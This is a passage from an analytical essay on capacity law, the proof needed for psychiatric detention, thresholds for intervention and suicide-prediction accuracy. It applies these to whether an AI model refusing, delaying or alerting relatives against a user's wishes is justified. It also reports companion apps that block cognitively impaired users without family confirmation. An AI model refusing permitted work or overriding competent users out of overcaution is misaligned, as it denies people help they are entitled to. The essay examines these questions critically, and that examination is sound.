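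It is fair to worry about this ruling, because someone who gives her own recovery no weight may use the same words as someone whom depression has left unable to weigh it. Two experienced psychiatrists who met this woman thought she was unable, and MacDonald himself called the case finely balanced. But under the Act the hospital has to prove that a patient lacks capacity, so she keeps the right to decide when the evidence is balanced. MacDonald added that even if she had been unable to weigh the information, he would have found it hard to decide that the cause was a disorder rather than a stubborn character and unusual values.

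Case C is easier. The patient is lucid, knows that stopping dialysis means death, and has not attempted suicide. If a woman could refuse dialysis days after telling people that she wanted to die, this patient can too. A diagnosis of depression would be a good reason to assess the patient's capacity, but it would not displace the presumption that the patient has it. The law on capacity would therefore not support an assistant that refused, for the patient's own good, to help with the letter. The assistant also doesn't have to assess the patient itself, because the letter is going to a hospital, where staff can do so in person before they stop treatment.

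The ruling applies more narrowly to case A, because it concerned a right to refuse medical treatment and gives nobody a right to have others keep a suicide plan secret. But it does rule out treating the wish to die as proof that the user can't decide. A person can also lose capacity temporarily. In *Re T*, a case about a refused blood transfusion, the Court of Appeal listed shock, fatigue, pain and drugs among the possible causes, according to The Independent's *Law report*. Any of these might affect a person writing to a chatbot in the middle of the night.

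### Detained people who can decide, and harmless people who can't

The man in *Re C* was a detained psychiatric patient with the capacity to refuse surgery, but that capacity would not necessarily have let him refuse psychiatric medication. England's Mental Health Act lets doctors treat a detained patient's mental disorder without consent, even if the patient has capacity, although long-term medication then requires a second opinion. In New York, since *Rivers v. Katz* (1986), a hospital must persuade a judge that a committed patient lacks the capacity to make the treatment decision before it can medicate them over their objection, except in an emergency. A woman detained there because she is suicidal can therefore still refuse a drug whose side effects she knows and hates, if she has the capacity to make that decision.

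It is also common for a person to lack capacity without meeting the criteria for detention. A man with advanced dementia may not understand what a mortgage is, and someone else may have to sign his papers, but if he lives safely with his wife, nobody has grounds to detain him.

An assistant that detects danger has therefore learned little about the user's capacity to decide. The user in case A has described a danger in detail and may or may not be able to make decisions. In case B, the user's rapid, apparently manic writing is a reason to doubt their capacity to make one financial decision, whether or not they are in physical danger.

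### Should riskier choices need more capacity?

In *Re T (An Adult) (Consent to Medical Treatment)*, Lord Donaldson held that a patient's capacity must be "commensurate with the gravity of the decision". Philosophers call this the sliding scale. The American bioethicist James Drane proposed a three-level version in the 1980s. A patient who accepts a safe treatment that will clearly help need only be aware of the situation and agree. If the treatment is more doubtful, the patient must understand the options and choose between them. The strictest level applies to dangerous choices that seem irrational to other people, such as refusing a simple cure for a fatal illness. The patient must then appreciate what the choice means and be able to explain it in terms of their own beliefs.

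Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock defended a similar view in *Deciding for Others* (1989). They wanted to balance a person's well-being against their interest in running their own life. They argued that a person should have to show more ability to decide when a choice could do great harm, because wrongly letting an incapable person make that choice is a worse mistake.

The scale has the odd consequence that a person can be competent to accept a treatment but not to refuse it. Suppose a woman has bacterial meningitis and her doctor recommends antibiotics. They will probably cure her, and without them she will probably die. Accepting them is safe and needs little capacity, while refusing them needs a lot. If her abilities are somewhere in between, she counts as competent only if she agrees with her doctor. Critics object that this is one decision, with the same facts and the same two options, and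 that a person who can only say yes hasn't been given a choice.

Buchanan and Brock accept this asymmetry. They reply that a finding of competence is a decision about whether others should respect a particular choice, rather than a measurement of the patient, like her height, and the two choices have very different consequences for her.

This explains why a doctor might treat the two answers differently, but it also means that a verdict of "incompetent" partly expresses a view about what is good for the patient. The English rule about unwise decisions is meant to keep that view out of the assessment. A better version, which Tom Beauchamp and James Childress favor in their textbook on medical ethics, requires the same level of ability in every case but stronger evidence of it when more is at stake. The woman with meningitis would then face a longer conversation about her refusal, but she wouldn't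 need to be any more capable than a patient who accepted treatment.

In case B, this version would let an assistant make a small payment without comment but ask several questions before transferring the user's life savings. The user might find the questions annoying but could still answer them and go ahead.

### Deciding for people or helping them decide

When a person in England lacks capacity, somebody else may decide for them in their best interests. This is called substitute decision-making. In the United States it often takes the form of guardianship, which covered more than 1.3 million adults and over $50 billion in assets as of 2018, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* (Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues, 2026).

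By contrast, Article 12 of the UN disability convention provides that people with disabilities have legal capacity "on an equal basis with others", and that states must give them access to the support they need to exercise it. Legal capacity means the right to have one's decisions count in law, not the mental ability to make them. In its General Comment No. 1 (2014), the convention's committee concluded that people must never lose that right because they lack mental ability. It called on states to replace substitute decision-making with supported decision-making, in which a trusted person or service helps someone understand the options and express a choice, but doesn't choose for them. If serious efforts fail to establish what the person wants, the committee said, others should follow the best interpretation of their will and preferences rather than their best interests.

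The committee also doubted that anyone can accurately assess the inner workings of another person's mind, and the King's College case gives some support to that doubt. But the committee's own standard is hard to apply when a person's preferences conflict. The user in case B wants to invest everything tonight, but a week ago may have wanted to keep the same money for retirement. Following the user's will requires choosing between these wishes, and it is hard to choose without asking whether mania has affected one of them, which is very close to testing capacity.

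Both approaches begin with helping the person, which an assistant can often do well. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* describes a randomized trial on coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. Patients who could ask a GPT-3.0 chatbot questions understood the risks significantly better than those who had the usual talk with a doctor, and the two groups were about equally satisfied. If an assistant doubts that a user understands something, it can explain it again in simpler words before anyone considers an override.

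### What a conversation shows about each ability

Expressing a choice is the easiest of the four abilities to observe in text. An assistant can also ask the next day whether the user still wants the same thing, though it can't be certain that the same person is typing.

Understanding is harder to judge. A clinician asks the patient to explain the treatment in their own words. An assistant can likewise ask the user in case B what will happen if the venture fails, but the user can copy the answer from the assistant's earlier message.

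A person's writing may show their reasoning, but people don't usually justify themselves to software, so an instruction given without reasons isn't a sign that they have none. Good arguments can also be misleading evidence of a person's reasoning if the assistant helped write them.

Appreciation is the hardest to assess because it depends on facts outside the conversation. To judge whether the user in case B is being realistic about the venture, the assistant would need to know whether it exists, who is running it and what other money the user has. In the King's College case, psychiatrists with access to the patient mistook her pessimism for distorted thinking, when some of it reflected what her doctors had told her. The opposite mistake also happens. *Clinicians' Guidelines for Assessing and Presenting Subtle Forms of Patient Incompetence* (Gutheil and Bursztajn, 1986) warns that depression,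 mania, paranoia and anorexia can impair a patient's competence so subtly that both clinicians and courts miss it.

Questions are still useful. The Act protects carers who take reasonable steps to find out whether a person has capacity and reasonably believe that the person lacks it. This protection covers care and treatment, so it wouldn't extend to a company that held a payment, but the standard is a helpful comparison. An assistant that asked the user in case B a few direct questions and got incoherent answers would have a far better reason to wait than one that reacted only to fast typing. English law also requires anyone deciding for another person to consider whether that person is likely to regain capacity and when. If the user may be calmer in the morning and the investment will still be available, there is little reason to settle the matter tonight.

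### Language models as assessors

Aydogan and colleagues ran the most direct test so far. They took the files of 234 adults whom Turkish courts had sent for assessment between 2018 and 2024 and turned each into an anonymous summary that left out the medical board's conclusion. ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet then chose among four kinds of legal measure and no measure at all. Gemini did best, agreeing with the board in 86.3 per cent of cases. That is only 20.5 percentage points more than a program would have scored by always answering "full guardianship", which the board had recommended for 65.8 per cent of these people.

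The models identified only about 30 per cent of the cases that called for a milder measure, meant for people who ask for help because of age, disability or illness. They mostly recommended full guardianship instead. This was partly because the measure depends on the person's own request, and the summaries didn't record whether anyone had made one. But Aydogan and colleagues also think the models gave too much weight to diagnoses and too little to the abilities people still had, and the English Act forbids inferring incapacity from a diagnosis alone.

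*Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* compared models with a panel of physicians on 44 cases about patient autonomy, including six on capacity and seven on refusing treatment. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, three unmodified models scored 0.73 with one another but only 0 to 0.32 with the physicians. After the researchers adapted the models, agreement with the physicians rose to between 0.73 and 0.82, but an assistant adapted this way would also reproduce any mistakes the panel made.

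*Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026) looked at symptoms rather than capacity. An actor played patients with depression, mania and schizophrenia in psychiatric interviews. Ten models read the transcripts, while 108 mostly early-career clinicians watched the videos. GPT-5.1, one of the two best models, rated 72 per cent of the symptoms correctly, against the clinicians' average of 68. On the mania interview it scored 76 against their 68, but this difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Some symptoms, such as restless movement or a blank expression, have to be seen, and GPT-5.1, working only from text, answered "not assessable" for these 63 per cent of the time.

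When they erred, clinicians tended to infer symptoms from too little evidence, while GPT-5.1 more often declined to judge. For an assistant deciding whether to override someone, declining to judge is usually the better mistake. But these transcripts came from interviews of about half an hour in which trained psychiatrists asked the right questions, and most conversations with an assistant include no such interview.

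A model's humility about its own judgment isn't much reassurance either. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with 35 physicians and psychologists on cases of neurodevelopmental disorder. In both groups, ratings of how well a patient functioned were not significantly associated with decisions about whether the patient should get support. The models' self-reported intellectual humility was higher than the experts', but it was unrelated to how consistent the models' decisions were.

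None of these studies tested an assistant on the capacity of a user it was actually talking to.

### Products that pass decisions to relatives

Some companies already sell AI products that move decisions from older users to their families. In *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 45 people with cognitive impairment who used medical question-and-answer assistants, health apps, memory trainers and companion chatbots. They interviewed 31 directly and relied on relatives or doctors for the other 14.

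When one man with mild impairment tried to change the time of a reminder, the app required family confirmation and wouldn't continue without a second person's face recognition. Other products sent abnormal health readings straight to caregivers or told users to consult relatives before deciding. The doctors in the study liked these arrangements because they made a responsible person accountable. Almost all the users with mild impairment found that safety features conflicted with their independence. "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity," said one who kept having to consult his family about things he could decide himself.

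The reminder app fails nearly every part of the English test. It doesn't presume capacity or try to help the user decide, and it applies one rule to a group of people because of their condition. Changing a reminder is also a very minor decision, though a wrong change to a medication reminder could matter.

Other features came closer to supported decision-making. When one man couldn't find his medicine, an app asked whether he had opened a particular drawer the day before, and he gradually remembered. But the man with the locked reminder complained that constant questions made him feel "suffocated" when he was tired.

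Users with severe impairment rarely appeared to object. Meng and colleagues warn against reading this as approval, because these users may have lost the ability to notice or express a problem, and their caregivers were often speaking for them. Some people do come to want tighter limits. One user with moderate impairment said such restrictions would once have made them angry but now suited them. A product could ask people, while their impairment is still mild, which decisions they would later want a relative to confirm, and record the answer as a simple advance directive.

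## The standard of proof and the cost of mistakes

People who judge whether someone is in danger, or has capacity, will sometimes be wrong. A doctor may detain a woman who would have been safe at home, or send home a man who kills himself that night. A standard of proof is the degree of confidence that decision-makers must reach before they act. Raising it reduces needless detentions but increases missed dangers, and lowering it does the reverse.

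### Addington v. Texas

In December 1975 police in Texas arrested Frank Addington for threatening his mother. The state had committed him temporarily seven times since 1969 and indefinitely three times, and his mother asked for another indefinite commitment. At a six-day trial the jury heard that he had serious delusions, had often threatened both his parents and had assaulted people in hospital. Two psychiatrists thought he was probably dangerous to himself and others. Addington admitted that he was mentally ill and disputed only whether he was dangerous.

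The judge told the jurors to look for "clear, unequivocal and convincing evidence", and they found against Addington. He argued on appeal that the state should have had to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, as in a criminal trial. One Texas court agreed. The state's highest court held that "more likely than not" was enough, so the judge's stricter instruction had only helped Addington.

In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected both positions. Chief Justice Burger, writing for all eight justices who took part, started from the idea that a standard of proof divides the risk of error between the two sides. Society has little stake in who wins a private dispute over money, so the two sides share the risk about equally and "more likely than not" is enough. In a criminal trial, society takes on almost all the risk.

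Burger thought splitting the risk of error equally was unfair to someone facing commitment, who could lose much more from a mistake than the state could. Commitment takes away a person's liberty and can leave a lasting stigma. Everyone behaves oddly now and then, and jurors using a low standard might commit someone because of a few isolated incidents. Texas also had no interest in confining people who weren't ill or weren't dangerous, so it was unclear what the state gained from a standard that would confine more of them.

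He had several reasons for not requiring the criminal standard. Commitment isn't punishment. Doctors, relatives and friends keep watching a patient, so a mistaken commitment is easier to correct than a mistaken conviction. A mistaken release may also be bad for the patient, because a person with a severe untreated illness is "neither wholly at liberty nor free of stigma". And psychiatric diagnosis depends so much on impressions that a state might never be able to prove beyond reasonable doubt that someone was both ill and likely to be dangerous.

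Some of these reasons are stronger than others. The Court had good reason to doubt that mistakes would be corrected, since in *Donaldson*, only four years earlier, it had seen one go uncorrected for nearly fifteen years. If psychiatrists can't be sure who is dangerous, their uncertainty is also a reason to confine fewer people on their word. *Clear but Unconvincing*, a later critique of the ruling, argues that the Court should have required proof beyond reasonable doubt and left the unreliability of psychiatric opinion to experts and legislatures. Burger's argument about mistaken releases was stronger, because a patient who goes free may starve, while a guilty man who goes free has not been harmed.

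The Court settled on clear and convincing evidence, a middle standard that some courts already used in fraud cases, where losing can damage a person's reputation. This is the constitutional minimum for indefinite commitment, and states may require more. Eight already required proof beyond a reasonable doubt by statute. Burger knew of no study comparing how jurors apply the three standards, and suspected they understood the middle one least. He still thought a higher standard would impress on jurors how serious the decision was.

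### The lower bar for an emergency hold

*Addington* was about indefinite commitment, and an emergency hold requires much less proof. According to Allegheny County's *Assisted Outpatient Treatment*, an official in the Pennsylvania county can order an emergency examination on "reasonable grounds", and a doctor or police officer can authorize one without a warrant.

*A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) describes what happens there in practice. Usually a relative or friend calls a public hotline. Officials approve 84 per cent of these calls, and the police then take the person to an emergency department, where a physician, who need not be a psychiatrist, must examine them within two hours. If the physician finds that mental illness makes the person a danger to themselves or others, the hospital can keep them for up to five days on that judgment alone. The limit varies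 between states, and 72 hours is also common. Doctors who want to hold someone longer must ask a court, which they did for 51 per cent of the holds, so roughly half of these detentions ended without a court weighing the evidence.

The law requires much less proof for a hold than for an indefinite commitment a few days later. A needless hold usually confines someone for a few days, while a needless indefinite commitment can confine them for years. The lower bar for a hold is therefore reasonable if the amount of proof should depend on how much harm a mistake would do.

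### A rule for choosing the threshold

Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, expresses this idea as a formula. Let p be the probability that a person will come to grave harm if no one intervenes. Let K be the harm of intervening when there was no need, and L the harm of failing to intervene when there was.

If a doctor acts, the chance that it was needless is 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)K. If the doctor does nothing, the expected cost is pL. Acting is the better choice when

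pL > (1 − p)K,

which rearranges to

p > K/(K + L).

Jellema (2025) explains in *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* that the law professor John Kaplan published an equivalent formula for criminal trials in 1967. When the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is one half. This is the "more likely than not" standard, and it matches Burger's remark about two litigants sharing the risk. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

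The justices in *Addington* did not give a percentage for clear and convincing evidence, but suppose it means 75 per cent. Let K be the harm of a needless detention and L the harm of a missed danger. Then K/(K + L) = 3/4, so 4K = 3K + 3L, and K = 3L. A judge who requires 75 per cent therefore treats a needless detention as three times as bad as a missed danger.

Kaplan's version counts only the harm done by mistakes. In 1971 Laurence Tribe, another law professor, proposed also counting the good and harm done by correct decisions. Detention is unpleasant even for a person whose life it saves. The formula still works if K is how much worse it is to be detained needlessly than to be rightly left alone, and L is how much worse it is to be wrongly left alone than to be rightly detained. This correction can change the threshold considerably. In one of Jellema's examples, counting the value of convicting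 the guilty lowers the criminal threshold from 91 per cent to 83.

It also means that L depends on how likely detention was to prevent the death. If detention would have prevented it only half the time, L is at most half the loss from the death, and if detention would not have prevented it at all, L is zero, so there is nothing to weigh against K.

People disagree widely about these values. Jellema reports a survey in which psychiatrists and former psychiatric patients compared restraining a hospital patient needlessly with failing to restrain one who needed it. The median former patient thought one needless restraint was as bad as 141 failures, while the median psychiatrist thought one failure was as bad as seven needless restraints. Under the formula, the threshold is about 99 per cent for the former patients and 12.5 per cent for the psychiatrists. In another study, judges chose thresholds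 for short-term commitment ranging from 1 to 56 per cent.

Jellema doesn't expect surveys to produce a consensus and suggests working back and forth instead, by estimating how bad each kind of mistake would be, looking at the threshold those estimates imply, and revising whichever seems less plausible, the estimates or the threshold. For an imaginary law that detained repeat violent offenders for up to two years, Jellema's first estimates gave a threshold of about 10 per cent, which seemed much too low, and revised ones gave about 50 per cent. To some extent this is adjusting the figures until they produce the desired answer, but anyone who does it openly has to state the new values, which others can then challenge.

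### The tiny threshold

For suicide, the formula sets a very low threshold. Suppose a needless hold lasts three days, and the person who would die has forty years left to live, or about 14,600 days. If a day in detention counts the same as a day of life lost, the threshold is 3/14,603, about 1 in 4,900. If each day of needless detention is ten times as bad as a lost day, the threshold is still only about 1 in 490, so a hospital that followed the rule could hold nearly five hundred people to reach one who would otherwise have died.

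In 1977 the psychologist John Monahan made a milder suggestion about violence, that it might be better for ten harmless people to spend three days in hospital than for one dangerous person to go free and kill someone in that time. That ratio gives a threshold of about 9 per cent.

Applying the 75 per cent standard to the chance of death gives an equally strange result. K would equal 3L, so a few needless days in hospital would be three times as bad as a preventable death, which hardly anybody believes. Either the standard applies to something other than the chance of death, or the formula leaves something out.

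Monahan and the law professor David Wexler gave the first of these answers in *A Definite Maybe* (1978), an article that the U.S. Supreme Court cited in *Addington*. They separated how sure a court must be from how likely the harm must be. A weather forecaster can be almost certain that the chance of rain is 30 per cent. Similarly, a judge can be almost certain that a patient wrote a farewell letter and told a nurse he would be dead by Sunday, and still think that he has only a one-in-ten chance of dying. The standard of proof applies to the present facts, such as the letter and the threat. How likely the harm must be depends on the meaning of "dangerous" in the statute.

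Burger's opinion doesn't clearly separate the standard of proof from the likelihood of danger that must be proved. He worried that a state could never prove beyond a reasonable doubt that someone was "likely to be dangerous", although "likely" already allows for doubt. Nobody in Addington's case disputed the facts, only whether they showed that he was likely to be dangerous.

The distinction explains the 75 per cent, but somebody still has to decide how large a chance of harm is enough. *Probability, Danger, and Coercion* notes that most states adopted California's word "dangerous" and that others refer to the "likelihood" of serious harm, but neither word specifies a probability. In *Delineating Sexual Dangerousness*, Vars (2012) examined American laws that allow indefinite detention of sex offenders who are likely to offend again. Vars asks whether a one per cent chance of a future crime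 could be clear and convincing evidence of dangerousness. If it could, the state could easily prove its case, and the demanding standard of proof would protect almost nobody.

He argues that courts must set the two together. Using assumptions that favored the government, he calculated the lowest chance of reoffending that could justify commitment. He found that only one of the twenty jurisdictions with laws allowing such commitment required a chance close to that high.

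### Rights that are more than costs

The other answer is that people have rights, and a right isn't just one more cost to add to K. *Risks, Rights, Statistics and Compulsory Measures* (Meyerson, 2009) uses an example by the law professor Charles Nesson. Twenty-five prisoners are in a yard with a guard. Twenty-four of them kill the guard while one hides in a shed, and the only witness is too far away to tell them apart. Any prisoner charged with the killing has a 96 per cent chance of being guilty. That is above the 91 per cent that Kaplan's formula produced, yet we would not convict a man on this evidence alone.

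Meyerson thinks that predictions of danger always rest on comparing a person with a group. Saying that a man has a 75 per cent chance of reoffending means that he shares certain traits with a group, three-quarters of whom reoffended. If the state locks up four hundred such people, about a hundred will be harmless. An experienced psychiatrist who relies on intuition makes the same kind of comparison less openly, using earlier patients. Meyerson concludes that people who seem dangerous have a right to have the risk of error tilted in their favor, with the community bearing most of it.

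Her argument concerns detention to protect other people, and it needs some adjustment for suicide. When a hospital holds a suicidal woman, she is the one who benefits if the doctors are right, so the community isn't trading her liberty for its own safety. But the people held needlessly are still not the person saved, and the hundreds of patients who each lost three days could fairly ask why they had to be detained to save a stranger.

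The difficulty is plainer in case C, the dialysis patient. The chance that this patient will die without treatment is close to 100 per cent, so if L is a death, the formula supports an override at almost any value of K. But the patient knows this and has decided that life on dialysis isn't worth having. Counting the death as a loss replaces the patient's judgment with somebody else's. A soft paternalist can repair the formula by redefining p as the chance that the person will come to harm they haven't competently chosen. That chance is low in case C, even though the patient is almost certain to die without treatment.

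Even the repaired formula gives very low thresholds when the user's capacity is in doubt. Respect for rights is a good reason to set the threshold higher than the formula does, but it doesn't determine how much higher. This is one reason legislatures use words like "substantial" and leave judges to work out what they mean.

### What detention did to patients in Pittsburgh

The three-day calculation assumed that a hold takes three days from a person and reliably prevents a death. Emanuel and colleagues tested something close to that assumption using Allegheny County records.

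Doctors try to detain the people at greatest risk, so comparing those they detained with those they released would be misleading. Emanuel and colleagues instead used the way emergency departments assign cases. A physician who finishes one case takes the next most urgent on the list, so chance largely determines who examines whom. Physicians near the bottom of the range hospitalized 64 per cent of the people they examined, compared with 93 per cent for those near the top. Of two similar patients arriving during the same shifts, one could go home and the other to a locked ward, depending on which doctor was free. The researchers confirmed that patients' recorded characteristics did not predict whether they got a doctor who was more or less likely to hospitalize people.

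The study covered 16,630 first-time examinations of adults under 65 between June 2014 and the end of 2023. It linked them to autopsy reports, criminal charges, earnings and stays in homeless shelters.

The results concern people whom some doctors would detain and others would not, about 43 per cent of the sample. If they had gone home, about 1.1 per cent would have died by suicide or overdose within three months. Detention raised that share by 1.0 percentage point, nearly doubling it. It also raised the share charged with a violent crime by 2.6 percentage points, from 3.3 per cent.

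Emanuel and colleagues think lost jobs and homes may be part of the explanation. More than half of these patients had worked in the year before. Employers often treat an unexplained absence as quitting, and patients rarely get the chance to call them. Detention cut earnings by $1,128 in the following quarter, about 19 per cent of what those with jobs had been earning, though mainly among people whose stays a court had extended. It also raised homeless shelter use in the month after the examination by 1.5 percentage points among people who had not used a shelter in the past year. It did not lead to more outpatient care afterwards, which is one of the main benefits a hospital stay is supposed to bring.

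These findings don't cover the patients whom every doctor would have detained, and those patients may well benefit from detention. The county detains 78 per cent of the people examined, so its borderline patients may be less ill than those in a place that detains a smaller share. They were still not mild cases, since about half of all examinations involved a reported suicide attempt, and the same was true for borderline patients. The main results held up under many changes to the method, but the study was too small to show which kinds of patients are harmed most by detention.

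This changes the formula more than any dispute about the value of liberty does. Among the borderline patients, detention added about one death for every hundred people, which makes L negative. Under the rule, detention is then not justified at any probability, because acting only makes sense if it helps. A doctor in Pittsburgh who knew that half her colleagues would send a patient home would have good reason to do the same, with a referral to voluntary care.

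### Whether fear of detention keeps people silent

Forcing treatment on one person may also discourage others from asking for help. Emanuel and colleagues quote Dainius Pūras, then the UN's special rapporteur on the right to health, who said in 2017 that coercion had made many people "fearful of seeking help" from mental health services. Coleman's article describes young people who no longer wanted to disclose suicidal feelings, but this is evidence of harm to people who had already been through the system, not of its effect on others.

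The Allegheny study provides only indirect evidence on this. The officials who answer the hotline also differ, with some approving 73 per cent of calls and others 95, so Emanuel and colleagues could test whether the examination itself did harm. They found no significant effect, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule one out. They also did not find that detained patients used less outpatient care afterwards, as they might if detention had destroyed their trust. Hospital records would not include someone who never calls a doctor because he has heard what happened to his neighbor, and the researchers say they did not study such effects.

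The size of this harm is therefore unknown, and it is easy to leave out because it comes from the policy as a whole rather than from any single detention. It could matter a lot for assistants. If users like the one in case A learn that the company sends external alerts, some will keep their plans to themselves, and the assistant will lose its chance to talk to them.

### The "thank you" argument

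People who force treatment on patients often expect the patients to be grateful later. *Coercion in psychiatric care* calls this the "thank you" test. If the test works, it avoids the problem of weighing liberty against safety, because the patients themselves say the force was worth it.

Many patients later approve of their involuntary admission. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* reports interviews with 1,353 patients in ten European countries three months after they were admitted involuntarily, and 62.6 per cent approved of the admission. Approval was lower in an English study described in *Psychiatric patients’ attitudes towards being hospitalized*, where 40 per cent of those interviewed again after a year thought their admission had been justified. A review cited in *Coercion in psychiatric care* found rates from 33 to 81 per cent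 across studies. In an American study, about half of the patients who had at first denied needing hospital later changed their minds.

The answers depend heavily on the question. In *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal*, two-thirds of patients recognized at discharge that they had needed to be in hospital, but only a little over a third were pleased that it had happened. It is perfectly consistent to think that the doctors were right and still resent what they did. In another study, 51 per cent of committed patients said that someone had violated them as a person during their care. (So did 38 per cent of voluntary patients, which suggests that the locked door isn't the only problem.)

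Patients who seem to approve of their treatment may only be resigned to it. *Exploring the initial experience of hospitalisation to an acute psychiatric ward* describes patients who had learned that arguing was useless. "I swallow the tablet and bite me tongue," said one. Others had come to believe that the stay was good for them. *Feeling coerced during voluntary and involuntary psychiatric hospitalisation* draws together many such interviews, including one with a patient who described losing control and being looked after as a first experience of care. Resigned and grateful patients may give the same answers on a questionnaire. More than a tenth of the patients in the European study were still in hospital when they answered, and might have had reasons to be agreeable.

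A deeper worry is that the treatment itself produces the approval. Doctors might detain and medicate a woman who believes her neighbors are poisoning her, and six weeks later she might no longer believe it and thank them. A cult might also abduct a man and work on him for six weeks until he thanks his abductors. His thanks may be just as sincere as hers, but they don't justify the abduction. The difference is that the woman can now judge her situation better than before, and we have reasons to think so that don't depend on her gratitude. For instance, she can test her beliefs against what she sees, and she has returned to the goals she had before she became ill. Those reasons support the treatment, and her thanks add fairly little to them.

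In the European study, patients who were medicated by force approved less often than the rest, 57.7 per cent against 64.6, and the difference remained after the researchers allowed for other factors. This counts against the crudest version of the worry, that medication simply produces approval, but it doesn't exclude subtler influences, such as pressure from staff or a wish to believe that a frightening experience had some purpose. The South African study found that patients with good insight were more often pleased about their admission, but this is hard to interpret because measures of insight partly record whether patients agree that they are ill.

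Even sincere approval comes too late to guide the decision, because a doctor on the night of the admission can only predict it. If the European figure of 62.6 per cent applied to every patient, approval would be more likely than not, but its probability would fall short of 75 per cent. If the patients who approved count in favor of force, then the 37.4 per cent who disapproved must count as people it wronged. About a third of the patients never gave an interview, and no one can ask those who died. Researchers also seldom ask people whom doctors sent home whether they are glad of it.

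Consent given in advance avoids most of these problems. A person who is well can write an advance directive before any treatment could have influenced them, and doctors can read it before they act. Naming an emergency contact in advance has the same advantages. Later approval is still useful for checking a policy. If a company sends external alerts, asking the users afterwards what they thought is one of the few ways to find out what harm its mistakes caused.

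### Thresholds for milder acts

An assistant can't detain anyone, so its needless interventions usually do much less harm than a hospital's, which lowers the threshold for intervening. But milder interventions also tend to prevent less harm, which raises the threshold again.

To see how the two effects combine, let D be the cost of a death, and suppose that an act prevents a share e of the deaths that would otherwise have happened. Everyone on whom the assistant acts bears the burden K, including those who really were in danger. The net benefit of acting rightly is then eD − K, and this takes the place of L. Putting it into K/(K + L) gives a simpler rule: act when

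p > K/(eD).

The figures in this table are invented and only illustrate how the rule works. The table assigns a harm of 1 to a refusal and a harm of 100,000 to a death.

| Act | Burden K | Share of deaths prevented, e | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to help with a request | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% |
| Messaging a friend the user chose in advance | 10 | 1 in 100 | 1% |
| Messaging a relative the user did not choose | 100 | 1 in 100 | 10% |
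| Detention for a few days | 1,000 | 1 in 20 | 20% |

On these numbers, a refusal needs ten times as much evidence as a message to a chosen friend, although it is the milder act, because refusing to write something rarely saves a life, while a friend can come over and stay the night. If refusals lead some suicidal users to close the chat when they have nobody else to talk to, e could be negative, and then no level of risk would justify refusing on these grounds. Messaging a relative is also risky when the company knows nothing about the family. If the relative is the reason for the user's despair, the burden could be ten times higher, raising the threshold to 100 per cent.

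The novelist in case D has given no sign of being in danger, so the chance of a death is far below 10 per cent and the assistant should write the note. In case A, a definite plan with a date would plausibly put the user above the 1 per cent needed for the assistant to message a friend the user had chosen. Whether it puts them above 10 per cent depends on how accurately anyone can predict suicide from such a statement, and on how likely the user is to be making a competent choice.

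For case B, D is the user's life savings. Suppose that waiting until morning would cost a user with a sound plan 1 per cent of the money, and that half of manic users would cancel the transfer after sleeping. The threshold is then 0.01/0.5, or 2 per cent. An assistant that applied this rule would delay many people who had planned their investment for months, and they would have some reason to object, even though they lost only a night. Asking a few questions first would spare many of them the delay, since good answers might bring the chance of mania below 2 per cent.

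## How well suicide and other harm can be predicted

A threshold of 1 or 10 per cent is useful only if somebody can estimate how likely a user is to come to harm. Suicide is rare in any given week, so even a very accurate detector raises mostly false alarms.

### Why most alarms are false

Four quantities determine how far anyone should trust an alarm:

- Sensitivity is the share of people heading for harm whom the detector flags.
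- The false positive rate is the share of everyone else whom it flags by mistake. (Researchers often report specificity instead, which is 100 per cent minus this rate.)
- The base rate is how common the harm is in the whole group.
- The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who would in fact come to harm.

Suppose 1,000,000 people use an assistant and 100 of them will attempt suicide this week. A detector flags 90 per cent of those 100 and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 999,900. That produces 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1 per cent of the alarms are correct.

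The company then hires people to read the flagged conversations. They keep 90 per cent of the true alarms and 5 per cent of the false ones, which leaves 81 true alarms and about 500 false ones. Of the remaining alarms, 14 per cent are correct, and the company has missed 19 of the 100 people it was looking for.

In general, if b is the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false positive rate, the positive predictive value is

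sb / (sb + f(1 − b)).

The base rate of 100 per million is invented, but official data suggest it is about right. SAMHSA (2026) surveyed more than 60,000 people and estimated that 0.9 per cent of American adults, or 2.3 million, attempted suicide in 2025. If each made one attempt, that is about 170 per million in an average week. The figure for an assistant's users could be higher or lower, because some people make several attempts, the survey leaves out people living in institutions, and users aren't a cross-section of American adults.

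The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | True alarms | False alarms | Correct | Correct after human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 14% |
| 170 attempts per million | 153 | 9,998 | 1.5% | 22% |
| Sensitivity of 100% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% | 15% |
| False positive rate of 5% | 90 | 49,995 | 0.2% | 3% |
| False positive rate of 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% | 62% |
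| One user in 100 will attempt suicide | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% | 94% |

Cutting the false positive rate improves the result a great deal, while catching every case barely improves it. The last row shows why the same detector can work well in a psychiatric emergency department but badly among the general public.

Human review may help less than the table suggests. The reviewers read the same text as the detector, so text that wrongly triggered the detector may well mislead them too. Review would also require a large staff. With a hundred million weekly users, the original example would produce about a million alarms a week, which would take about 4,200 full-time reviewers at ten minutes per alarm.

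### The clinical record

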